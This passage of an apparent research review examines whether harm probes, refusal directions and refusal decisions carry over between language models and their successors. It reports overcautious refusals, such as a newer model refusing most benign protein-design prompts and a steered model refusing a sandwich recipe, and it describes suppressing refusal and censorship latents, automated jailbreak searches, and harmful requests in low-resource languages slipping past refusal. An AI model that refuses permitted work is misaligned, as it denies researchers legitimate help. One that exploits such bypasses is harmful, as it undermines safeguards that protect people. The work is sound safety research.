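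Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of two models' representations by comparing nearest neighbours, which works even if the models don't share coordinates. Suppose one model places "How do I pick a lock?" closest to prompts 1, 2 and 3, and another places it closest to prompts 2, 3 and 4. Two of the three neighbours match, so the score for that prompt is 2/3. Between language models and image models, the average score rose with the language model's ability but reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

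The score is well above chance, at least. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. With the paper's settings of 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01.

Other similarity measures give weaker evidence of agreement between models. Gröger and colleagues found that large models can look similar because their activations have more entries and because researchers search more layers for the best match. They shuffled the items to estimate the scores that unrelated representations would get, then corrected for those scores in 204 pairs of language and image models. The correction reduced the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall geometry, but left it near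 0.85 for nearest neighbours. Better models seem to agree more on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

Two language models trained on much of the same text should be easier to match than a language model and an image model. The cause of the similarity is disputed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects an underlying reality as the explanation, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Translating between two models' representations could work whatever the cause of their similarity.

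### Translating a direction by rotation

According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), the hypothesis predicts a match only "up to some transform". Two models might have the same arrangement of concepts, but with one rotated relative to the other. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best lines them up.

One starts by running the same sentences, called anchors, through a source model and a target model. The anchors need no labels and do not have to mention harm. One then subtracts each model's mean activation, so that both sets of points are centred on zero. Let aᵢ be the centred activation of sentence i in the source model and bᵢ its centred activation in the target. The aim is to find the matrix R that minimises

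Σ ‖bᵢ − R aᵢ‖²

where R may rotate or reflect the points but not stretch them. To find R, one computes a table M that records how each entry in the target varies with each entry in the source, and splits it into three parts by a standard method called singular value decomposition:

M = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ = U S Vᵀ

U and V only rotate or reflect, while S only stretches. Leaving out the stretch gives the best rotation:

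R = U Vᵀ

A probe with direction w in the source model becomes a probe with direction Rw in the target.

Suppose that each model's activations have two entries and that four anchors have these centred activations:

| Anchor | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The rows of M are (0, −2) and (8, 0), and its stretches are 8 and 2. Removing the stretches leaves R, whose rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0). R is a quarter turn, which moves any point (x, y) to (−y, x).

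The harm direction (4, 2) from the report's first example therefore becomes (−2, 4). Harmful prompt D had the activation (5, 3) there, and harmless prompt A had (1, 1). If the target model represents them as (−3, 5) and (−1, 1), the translated direction gives them the same scores as before, 26 and 6. The untranslated direction would give both prompts the same score, −2.

### Translated probes in four model families

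In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Engin Deniz Alpman and Hüseyin Oktay Altun tested this method on six chat models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model can serve as the source for the other five, which makes 30 ordered pairs. The anchors were 600 neutral sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

The probes used the difference of means at the last token of the formatted prompt, about 60% of the way through the layers. For each pair, Alpman and Altun compared the translated probe with one trained on the target itself. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, they report how much of the AUC above 0.5 the translated probe kept. On XSTest, for example, the two AUCs were 0.970 and 0.976, and 0.470/0.476 is about 99%. The AUCs in the table are medians for the 12 pairs within and between the Qwen and Gemma families. The other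 18 pairs include Llama or OLMo:

| Property | AUC, translated probe | AUC, target's own probe | Kept, 12 pairs | Kept, other 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (hh-rlhf) | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe request (XSTest) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult problem (MATH-500) | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

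The translated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance accuracy when classifying properties of the prompt, but less when classifying whether a statement was true. Vocabulary alone does not explain the result. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts, the translated probes reached an AUC of 0.95, while two classifiers given only the text reached 0.76.

The translated probes also worked as filters. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of XSTest's safe prompts, they caught 81% of the unsafe ones, compared with 86% for the target models' own probes. Logistic regression probes, tuned for accuracy on the source model, caught only 51% after translation. Such probes give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, and the models match less well in those directions.

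Translation offers little to a developer who still has the labelled prompts. A new probe trained on at most four labelled examples from the target model matched a translated probe on XSTest, and 19 examples were enough on hh-rlhf. Alpman and Altun recommend translation mainly for cases where the original prompts are private or no longer exist.

A translated probe can work well even if its direction differs considerably from the target model's own. Alpman and Altun compared the two directions after correcting for noise and for the part of the space that the anchors did not cover. For the XSTest probes, agreement was 0.51 in the first 12 pairs and 0.30 in the other 18, where 1 is full agreement. Tsatsos's probes also still worked after large rotations between base models and their successors.

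### Labels that depend on the model

Translation worked less well for sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to match the user's opinion. The label here depends on the model as well as the prompt, because one model may change its answer where another does not. Across 12 pairs of four models, translated difference-of-means probes had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for the target model's own probes. For logistic regression probes, the figures were 0.62 and 0.82.

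To find the cause, Alpman and Altun first graded the source model's probe on the source's own activations but against the target's behaviour. This step involves no translation, so any loss comes from the models behaving differently. They then translated the probe. The table gives the results for the difference-of-means probes on prompts where the user's opinion ran against both models' own answers:

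| Activations | Behaviour to predict | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.913 |
| Source | Target | 0.800 |
| Target | Target | 0.798 |

Almost all of the loss occurred before translation. On these prompts, the two models behaved the same way only 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26. On the full set of 300 prompts, the models agreed more often and the loss was smaller, but translation caused about two-thirds of it. The test covered only 32 claims, so the exact split is uncertain.

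Refusal resembles sycophancy in this respect. A request for a bomb recipe is the same request whichever model reads it, but models can differ in whether they refuse it. A translated probe for refusal might therefore predict what the old model would have refused, which would make it a poor guide to the successor's behaviour where the two models differ.

### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun tried five maps more flexible than the Procrustes rotation, including two neural networks and ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. All five reproduced the activations of held-out neutral sentences more closely than the rotation did, but gave worse probes. Increasing the number of anchors from 600 to 20,000 did not change this. With 20,000 anchors, ridge regression explained 66% of the variation in the activations, compared with 41% for the rotation with the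 best single change of scale. Yet the average AUC on the four properties in the first table was 0.870 for ridge regression and 0.891 for the rotation.

Suppose, for example, that the two models' entries already line up and have equal variance. Across neutral sentences, the first entries have a correlation of 0.9 and the second entries only 0.2. The map with the smallest error multiplies the first entry by 0.9 and the second by 0.2, because shrinking predictions toward the average reduces error when the correlation is weak. A harm probe with weights (1, 3) relies mainly on the second entry, but after this map its effective weights are (0.9, 0.6), so it relies mainly on the first. The best-fitting rotation would predict the activations less accurately but leave the probe's weights at (1, 3).

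Real activations show the same imbalance. The strongest quarter of the directions contained 97.3% of the variation in the neutral text, but the target's probe for difficult problems had 40% of its weight in the other three quarters. Ridge regression kept 88% of the signal in the strongest quarter and 12% in the weakest. A developer who chose a map by how well it fits ordinary text could therefore choose one that transfers the concept of harm poorly.

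The content of the anchors matters too. Using unlabelled prompts from the same field as the test raised the average AUC from 0.878 to 0.902, though most of the gain was on TruthfulQA. The two harm tests were already close to their ceiling.

### Translating interventions

A translated probe shows that harm is readable from the target model's activations, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, two studies from October 2026 translated interventions, which change a model's activations, instead of probes.

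Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, questioned the assumption that each layer in one model has a single counterpart in another. Their method, MATCHA, reconstructs each layer of one model from a mixture of the other's layers, with weights that vary with the prompt. They trained it on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Restricting the mixture to a single layer made the matches worse, so some apparent differences between two models may come from comparing the wrong layers.

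An intervention on refusal still changed behaviour after MATCHA translated it, and it had a larger effect than with any other map in the comparison. A translated probe that predicts wrong answers to trivia questions did less well, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69. Its label depends on the model's own knowledge, which may partly explain the weaker result, as with sycophancy. MATCHA is a flexible map of the kind that did badly in Alpman and Altun's tests, but Sudakov and colleagues did not compare it with Procrustes alignment. They also cite a January 2026 paper by Tony Cristofano, who makes the stronger claim that refusal circuits are universal across language models.

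*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studied tool calls, in which a model asks a program to do something such as search a database. In one test case, a user wants to exclude job applicants who live in low-income neighbourhoods. A model can decline such a request in words and still issue the call. The researchers found a direction in a small model that was associated with unsafe calls. They then translated it into a larger model from the same family, using a map fitted only to harmless inputs.

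Moving activations away from the unsafe end of the direction reduced unsafe calls by about 8 percentage points in the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model and by 35 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Performance on legitimate tool tasks hardly changed. The researchers did not test the intervention in the larger Qwen model because they had no unsafe calls from it to use in choosing the intervention's strength.

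These results are limited evidence of a shared notion of harm. Random directions had almost no effect in the larger models, but pushing activations the other way in Llama-3.1-70B had a larger effect with a direction computed from shuffled labels than with the translated one. Part of the effect may therefore come from a general tendency to issue calls, not from anything specific to harm. Estimates of the reduction in that model also ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which language model graded the calls. And models in the same family come from one developer and probably have similar training data, so successful transfer between them is little evidence that directions would transfer between unrelated models.

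### Norms that one model has and another lacks

Translation starts from a concept that researchers already have in mind. To look for differences they had not thought of, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared unrelated models with a new dictionary, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. An ordinary crosscoder is biased towards shared latents, so the new version reserves part of the dictionary for each model:

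ĥ(A) = latents reserved for A + shared latents

ĥ(B) = latents reserved for B + shared latents

Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors. A latent reserved for model A cannot help reconstruct model B, so training does not push it to become shared. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the design to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that exist in only one language.

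Jiralerspong and Bricken first compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B. One of the latents reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it gave a more truthful account when the researchers suppressed this latent and produced propaganda when they strengthened it. A latent reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. The researchers also used the shared part of the dictionary to transfer a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, where it had a similar effect.

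In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek student built on Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. GPT-OSS often declines to write out song lyrics, while the DeepSeek model readily tries, a difference the researchers had not expected. Suppressing the latent made GPT-OSS attempt the lyrics to "Bohemian Rhapsody", though it mostly made them up. Strengthening the latent made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

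The copyright latent concerns a kind of request that one model treats as forbidden and the other does not. A harm direction computed from prompts about bombs and abuse might translate almost perfectly between these two models without revealing this difference. The censorship latent also appeared in the DeepSeek student, and may have come from its teacher or from Qwen. Anthropic notes that the method cannot determine where a latent comes from.

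The dictionary is built to reserve some latents for one model, so a latent's place in a reserved section does not prove that the other model lacks it. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately. They fitted a linear map between the models, used it to translate each latent's direction, and had Claude compare the direction's effects on the two models. The political and copyright latents all received the highest score for exclusivity. But the map was fitted by least squares, which shrinks weak directions, and a direction for censorship might be weak in ordinary text. If so, the test would make these latents look more exclusive than they are.

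The method also produces many false positives. In artificial data with known concepts, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. In the real models, most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad censorship latent appeared in all five training runs and the American superiority latent in four, but narrower latents, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three.

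Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations. Llama presumably represents the Communist Party's positions but has no direction that affects its answers in the same way. So two models can share a concept even if only one has learned a norm about it.

### Does a successful translation imply a shared meaning?

Alpman and Altun's probes show that six models from four developers each contain enough information to reproduce the harm labels that researchers supplied. This does not establish that the models have the same notion of harm. Probes can also reproduce labels for properties that have nothing to do with values. A translated probe that distinguished database queries from ordinary questions had an AUC of 0.989.

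The stronger conclusion faces a philosophical problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to the convergence hypothesis. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone does not settle whether the state represents only dogs or both dogs and badly lit horses. Finding a matching state in a second brain does not settle it either, because both states could represent dogs and badly lit horses.

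The difficulty is easy to reproduce with harm. Suppose the source model's direction tracks whether an activity is illegal, the target's tracks whether it is physically dangerous, and the translation turns one into the other:

| Request | Source: illegal | Target: dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build a bomb | Yes | Yes |
| Bake bread | No | No |
| Copy an album to sell | Yes | No |
| Climb a cliff without a rope | No | Yes |

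The translated probe would have an AUC of 1 on a test set made up of requests like the first two. Only requests like the last two would reveal that the models have different concepts. High scores on XSTest and hh-rlhf therefore don't show that models share a concept of harm unless the models also agree on new and disputed cases.

Landau and Keren suggest that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. By that standard, the intervention studies are more informative than the probes, because they show that a translated direction changes what the target model does. They still do not identify which concept the direction represents, because in the example above, a direction for danger and a direction for illegality could both make a model refuse to help with a bomb.

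The models learned from overlapping text, much of it written by people with similar views about what is harmful, so even real agreement between them would not show that they had converged on a fact about the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that resemble humans. If agreement comes from common data, it should last in successor models only as long as developers keep using similar data. Sam and colleagues found that changing the safety material in pretraining changed how well a model separated safe from unsafe text. Researchers could test whether agreement depends on common data by training models from scratch on collections of text with conflicting views about a norm, such as copyright, and checking whether a translated probe still works on requests where those views conflict.

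## Does the successor draw the line in the same place?

A successor may have a readable direction for harm and still refuse different requests than its predecessor did. Researchers can test this directly by giving both versions the same requests and comparing their decisions one by one. Outsiders can do this even with commercial models whose internals they cannot see. But most published comparisons report only how often each version refuses or gives a harmful answer.

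### Rates across generations

Refusal behavior seems fairly stable within a model family. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected over 7.1 million responses from 21 open models on four sets of prompts. One set, ToxiGen, contains hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. On its harmless prompts, the refusal rate rose only from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the Llama models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.12% of the toxic ones. Every generation of Qwen models refused few harmless prompts. But the study covered only a few generations per family, and the difference between the two families was not statistically significant.

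These rates don't show whether Llama 3.1 refuses the same prompts as Llama 2. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets of refused prompts could be anywhere from 0, if the sets share no prompts, to 0.77 (6.62/8.61), if Llama 3.1 refuses every prompt Llama 2 does and some others. The overall rates also don't show differences between topics. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people, nearly twice its overall rate.

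Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found larger shifts in eight models that accept both text and images. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and annotators rated the responses of four models and their successors. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded:

| Older model | Newer model | Success, older | Success, newer |
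|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also depended on the type of prompt. Success rose from 9% to 27% for prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% for text alone, so GPT-5 was more permissive only when prompts included images. This contrast is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives GPT-4o's text-only rate as about 4%. If that figure is right, both rates rose. Different groups of annotators also rated the two generations, so some of the shift may come from how strictly each group rated the answers.

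Changes of this size are common. *The Moving Target* (2026) reports an average change of 8 percentage points on trustworthiness tests across 40 comparisons of adjacent generations of open chat models. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

### A moved threshold or a changed concept?

A successor that refuses more requests may have a different notion of harm, or it may apply the same notion more strictly. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the standard formulas to refusals:

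d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z is Φ⁻¹, the function used earlier to convert AUC into separation for probes, and d′ is that same separation between the two classes. The criterion, c, is how many standard deviations the model's threshold lies from the midpoint between the classes. A negative c means the threshold lies on the harmless side, so the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a parent refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. The table compares it with two possible successors:

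| Model | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 84% | 16% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Stricter successor | 93% | 31% | 1.48 | −0.50 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Less discerning successor | 84% | 31% | 0.99 | −0.50 | 1.49 | −0.25 |

The stricter successor refuses a larger share of harmful requests than its parent, but also almost twice as many harmless ones. Its d′ is still close to 2, so it distinguishes the two classes about as well as its parent did, but its threshold for refusing is half a standard deviation lower. The less discerning successor refuses the same extra share of harmless requests without refusing any larger share of harmful ones, so its d′ falls.

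The calculation needs both harmful and harmless prompts. Ford and colleagues used only prompts meant to draw out harm, so we cannot tell from their results whether the newer Claude and GPT models are worse at recognising harm or just less ready to refuse. The newer models gave fewer outright refusals, which would fit either explanation.

A threshold can move without any change to the model. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests. The average c was 0.55 when the prompt stressed answering and 0.30 when it stressed refusing. The effect on d′ was smaller and less consistent. More explicit instructions lowered c further but had no reliable effect on d′. A developer who changes the default system prompt along with the model could therefore mistake the prompt's effect for a difference between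 model versions.

Some successors do differ in d′. Llama 3.3 70B had a d′ of 2.29, while the student DeepSeek built on it had 0.98. A different threshold alone would not produce this gap. But Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals, so a model that answers harmful requests with safe alternatives or a clarifying question would also get a low d′. They point out that they measured refusal behaviour, not a model's ability to recognise harm.

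#### Comparing the refused sets

An unchanged d′ doesn't prove that the concept is unchanged, because d′ depends only on the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Those rates stay the same if the successor stops refusing one harmful request and starts refusing another. Detecting this requires comparing which requests each model refuses.

Suppose a model gives every request a harm score and refuses those above a threshold. The next table shows a parent and two successors. One successor has the same scores but a lower threshold. The other has the same threshold but scores requests by physical danger, whereas the parent gave more weight to illegality:

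| Request | Parent | Lower threshold | Different concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a bomb | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Pick a neighbour's lock | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Copy an album to sell | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Climb a cliff without a rope | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Stop a Python process | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Threshold* | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The parent refuses the requests about the bomb, the lock and the album. The successor with the lower threshold refuses these three and the one about the cliff. If two models give requests the same scores, the model with the lower threshold refuses everything the other refuses, because any request above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. The successor with the different concept refuses the cliff request but now helps to copy the album, so it refuses as many requests as its parent even though two decisions have changed.

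Flips in both directions count against a pure threshold shift. Flips in only one direction are weaker evidence for one, because a broader concept of harm can also produce them. For example, a successor that kept the parent's scores and threshold but also refused anything about climbing would refuse everything the parent refused and more. The newly refused requests can help distinguish the two cases. A lower threshold should add requests that scored just below the old threshold, while a new rule may add requests that the parent scored as completely harmless.

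Some flips in refusal verdicts are noise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between repeat runs of the same model, even though the model always chose its most likely next token. This happens because servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic. That can change one token, and with it the rest of the answer. The flips nearly cancelled out, so refusal rates barely moved. A comparison of two versions needs repeat runs of each, because a few flips in both directions would appear even if nothing had changed.

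### Three versions of Claude Opus

In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, compared successive versions of Claude Opus prompt by prompt. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work on different proteins. The benign prompt concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use one a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Each version of Opus received all 141 prompts five times, with the same system prompt. The table shows how often it refused:

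| Prompts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By majority vote over the five trials, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made the same decision on all 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign and 2 borderline, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. In the 703 individual trials that the researchers could match, 112 answers became refusals and one refusal became an answer.

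One refused set contains the other, as a lower threshold would predict. The kinds of task involved also fit this explanation. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the tasks in advance by how directly someone could put the results to use. Here are the benign prompts, with the most directly usable kind of task first:

| Task | Benign prompts | Newly refused by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a protein's stability | 3 | 0 (all refused before) |
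| Enzyme design | 8 | 2 (most refused before) |
| Designing a protein that binds to another | 9 | 8 |
| Designing a new protein | 6 | 5 |
| Sequence design | 6 | 3 |
| Protocol design | 5 | 1 |
| Writing analysis scripts | 5 | 0 |
| Predicting a protein's structure | 5 | 2 |

The earlier versions already refused most prompts in the top two rows. Most of the new refusals come in the next three rows, with few below them. Either a lower threshold for refusing along this ranking or a new rule against designing proteins would produce roughly this pattern, so the data don't show whether the threshold fell or the concept broadened. The two refusals about structure prediction don't fit a lower threshold, and the numbers are small.

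#### What the ceiling hides

Weidener and colleagues describe the change as a loss of calibration. They measure it with Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones, which fell from 0.667 in Opus 4.6 to 0.234 in Opus 4.7. The change does hinder legitimate researchers. But J can fall when only the refusal threshold moves, as in the invented example above, where it falls from 0.68 for the parent to 0.62 for the stricter successor. The drop therefore does not show that Opus 4.7 is worse at telling dangerous work from harmless work.

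The three versions also refused every dual-use prompt, so the hit rate could not rise. Signal detection can't correct for this. The usual adjustment for perfect scores treats 235 refusals in 235 trials as a hit rate of 99.8%, which makes d′ fall from about 3.3 in Opus 4.6 to 2.1 in Opus 4.7. But if d′ had stayed at 3.3 and only the threshold had moved, Opus 4.7 would miss about 3 dual-use prompts in 100,000, and no test with 235 trials could tell such a model from one that misses 1 in 500. To distinguish a drop in d′ from a shift in threshold, researchers would need harmful prompts that the older version sometimes answered.

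#### A change outside the model?

The decisions may come from filters around the model rather than from the model itself. In a follow-up test, Anthropic's service returned most of the refusals as filtered content, not as answers in which the model declined. In the main test, the stated reason for 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models was safety policy. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute their results to the whole service, including any filters, and not to the model's weights.

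A shared filter would also explain several other results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different model, refused 32.3%, 91.5% and 100% of the three kinds of prompt, almost exactly the same as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed in only 6 of 703 trials, or 0.9%, which is a lower rate than some models show between their own repeat runs. In the follow-up test, changing the system prompt moved the overall refusal rates of the two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other three models. If there was such a filter, neither the agreement between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 nor the break at Opus 4.7 is evidence of whether a notion of harm carried over. Anthropic may also have deliberately changed its policy on which biology requests to refuse.

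### From test prompts to new requests

Suppose a developer finds that a parent and its successor disagree on only 1% of test prompts. How much could they disagree on the requests that customers send? The answer depends on how different those requests are from the test. Let p(x) be the probability of request x in the test and q(x) its probability in use. If no request is more than 20 times likelier in use than in the test, then q(x) ≤ 20 p(x). Adding up over all the requests on which the models disagree gives

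disagreement in use = Σ q(x) ≤ 20 × Σ p(x) = 20 × 1% = 20%

Disagreement can reach this limit. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, 500 of them about computer security, and the models disagree on 100 prompts, all about security. If a company uses the model only for security work, each security prompt is 20 times as likely to come up as in the test, and the models would disagree on 100 out of 500, or 20%. If all the disagreements had been about cooking, the same company would see none. Reporting disagreement by topic is therefore more useful than reporting one overall figure.

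The 1% is also an estimate. If it comes from 10 disagreements in 1,000 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be 1.8%, which raises the limit to about 37%. Even a test of 300 prompts with no disagreements is compatible with a true rate of 1%, and so with 20% disagreement in use. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, decisions changed on 23 of 141 prompts, so the limit reaches 100% and becomes useless once requests can be about six times likelier in use than in the test.

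If the test leaves out a kind of request, p(x) is zero for those requests, so no multiple of p(x) limits q(x). The two versions could disagree on every request of that kind even if they agree on every test prompt. Any conclusion about these requests needs an assumption about how each model generalises, which the test cannot supply.

People who look for a model's weaknesses also break the assumption, because they send requests that would be extremely rare in an ordinary test. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that draw harmful answers from four generations of Google's Gemma. The search succeeded in 19% of attempts on Gemma 2, 34% on Gemma 3 and 12% on Gemma 4. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts that worked on one generation also worked on another. Cybercrime was the weakest area in the first three generations, but that weakness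 almost disappeared in Gemma 4, which remained weak on misinformation.

The overlap is low partly because the search tailored its prompts to one model at a time. But models also fail on different prompts when they are all given the same set. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, and 159 of those drew one from only a single model. A test built from the predecessor's known failures would therefore miss many of the successor's.

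### Uneven reach across languages

Translating a request can test how far a notion of harm extends, because it changes the wording but not the meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed refusal directions from prompts in one language and tested whether these affected refusals in the others.

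A refusal direction computed from English prompts strongly affected refusals in every other language tested, and so did directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel. Yet the models refused less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English but 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, which means that harmful requests in some languages do not activate the shared refusal mechanism strongly enough.

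Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources for training language models. In October 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the chat model Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts. It also gives the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters (1 for complete separation, around 0 for none):

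| Language | Compliance | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The Belarusian direction worked in most of the languages Ivanova tested it on, but Ivanova concludes that directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts do not reliably affect refusals in any language, including their own. One exception in the paper's figures is that the Tajik direction had a sizeable effect in Belarusian. Strengthening the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse in these languages, but harmful requests seldom make it do so.

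The study tested only one model and relied on machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of related languages. The refusal signal may also lie elsewhere in the network. The Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, but resembled it more at later layers.

These two studies show that a model's concept of harm can include a request in English but not its translation, though neither study compared a model with its successor. A successor could therefore agree with its parent on every English prompt and still disagree widely in Tajik.

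### Internal concepts and decisions in the same models

Very little work compares both the internal concepts and the decisions of the same two versions. Tsatsos showed that harm probes still work on distilled and chat successors but did not measure what those models refuse. Weidener and colleagues measured refusals in Claude Opus, but outside researchers have no access to its activations. Galichin and colleagues found that only 5 of the 64 latents that respond most to harm were the same in a base model and its chat version, but they did not establish whether the two would classify the same requests as harmful. A transferred probe can't substitute for the successor's own decisions, because such probes flag many harmless requests that sound alarming.

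Cao and colleagues came closest to testing this, with probe scores and judged answers for 138 fine-tuned models. But they judged answers only to harmful requests, and most of the original models already refused nearly all of these. After fine-tuning, those models could start answering many requests they had refused, but there were few left for them to start refusing, so the study had little chance of finding changes in both directions. Testing whether the line had changed shape would also require harmless and disputed requests.

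Two separate studies allow part of a joint comparison, because DeepSeek's student built on Qwen2.5-32B appears both in Tsatsos and in Gupta and Tanwisuth. The base model's probe separated safe from unsafe prompts in the student with an AUC of 0.941. The student's refusals had a d′ of 1.18, which corresponds to an AUC of only 0.80. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap suggests that the student represents more about harm than its refusals reflect. The comparison doesn't show where the student's parent would have drawn the line.

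In related work on computer security, *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) found that a fine-tuned model kept its parent's internal representation of malicious code, but that for some inputs this representation pushed the verdict in the opposite direction from before.
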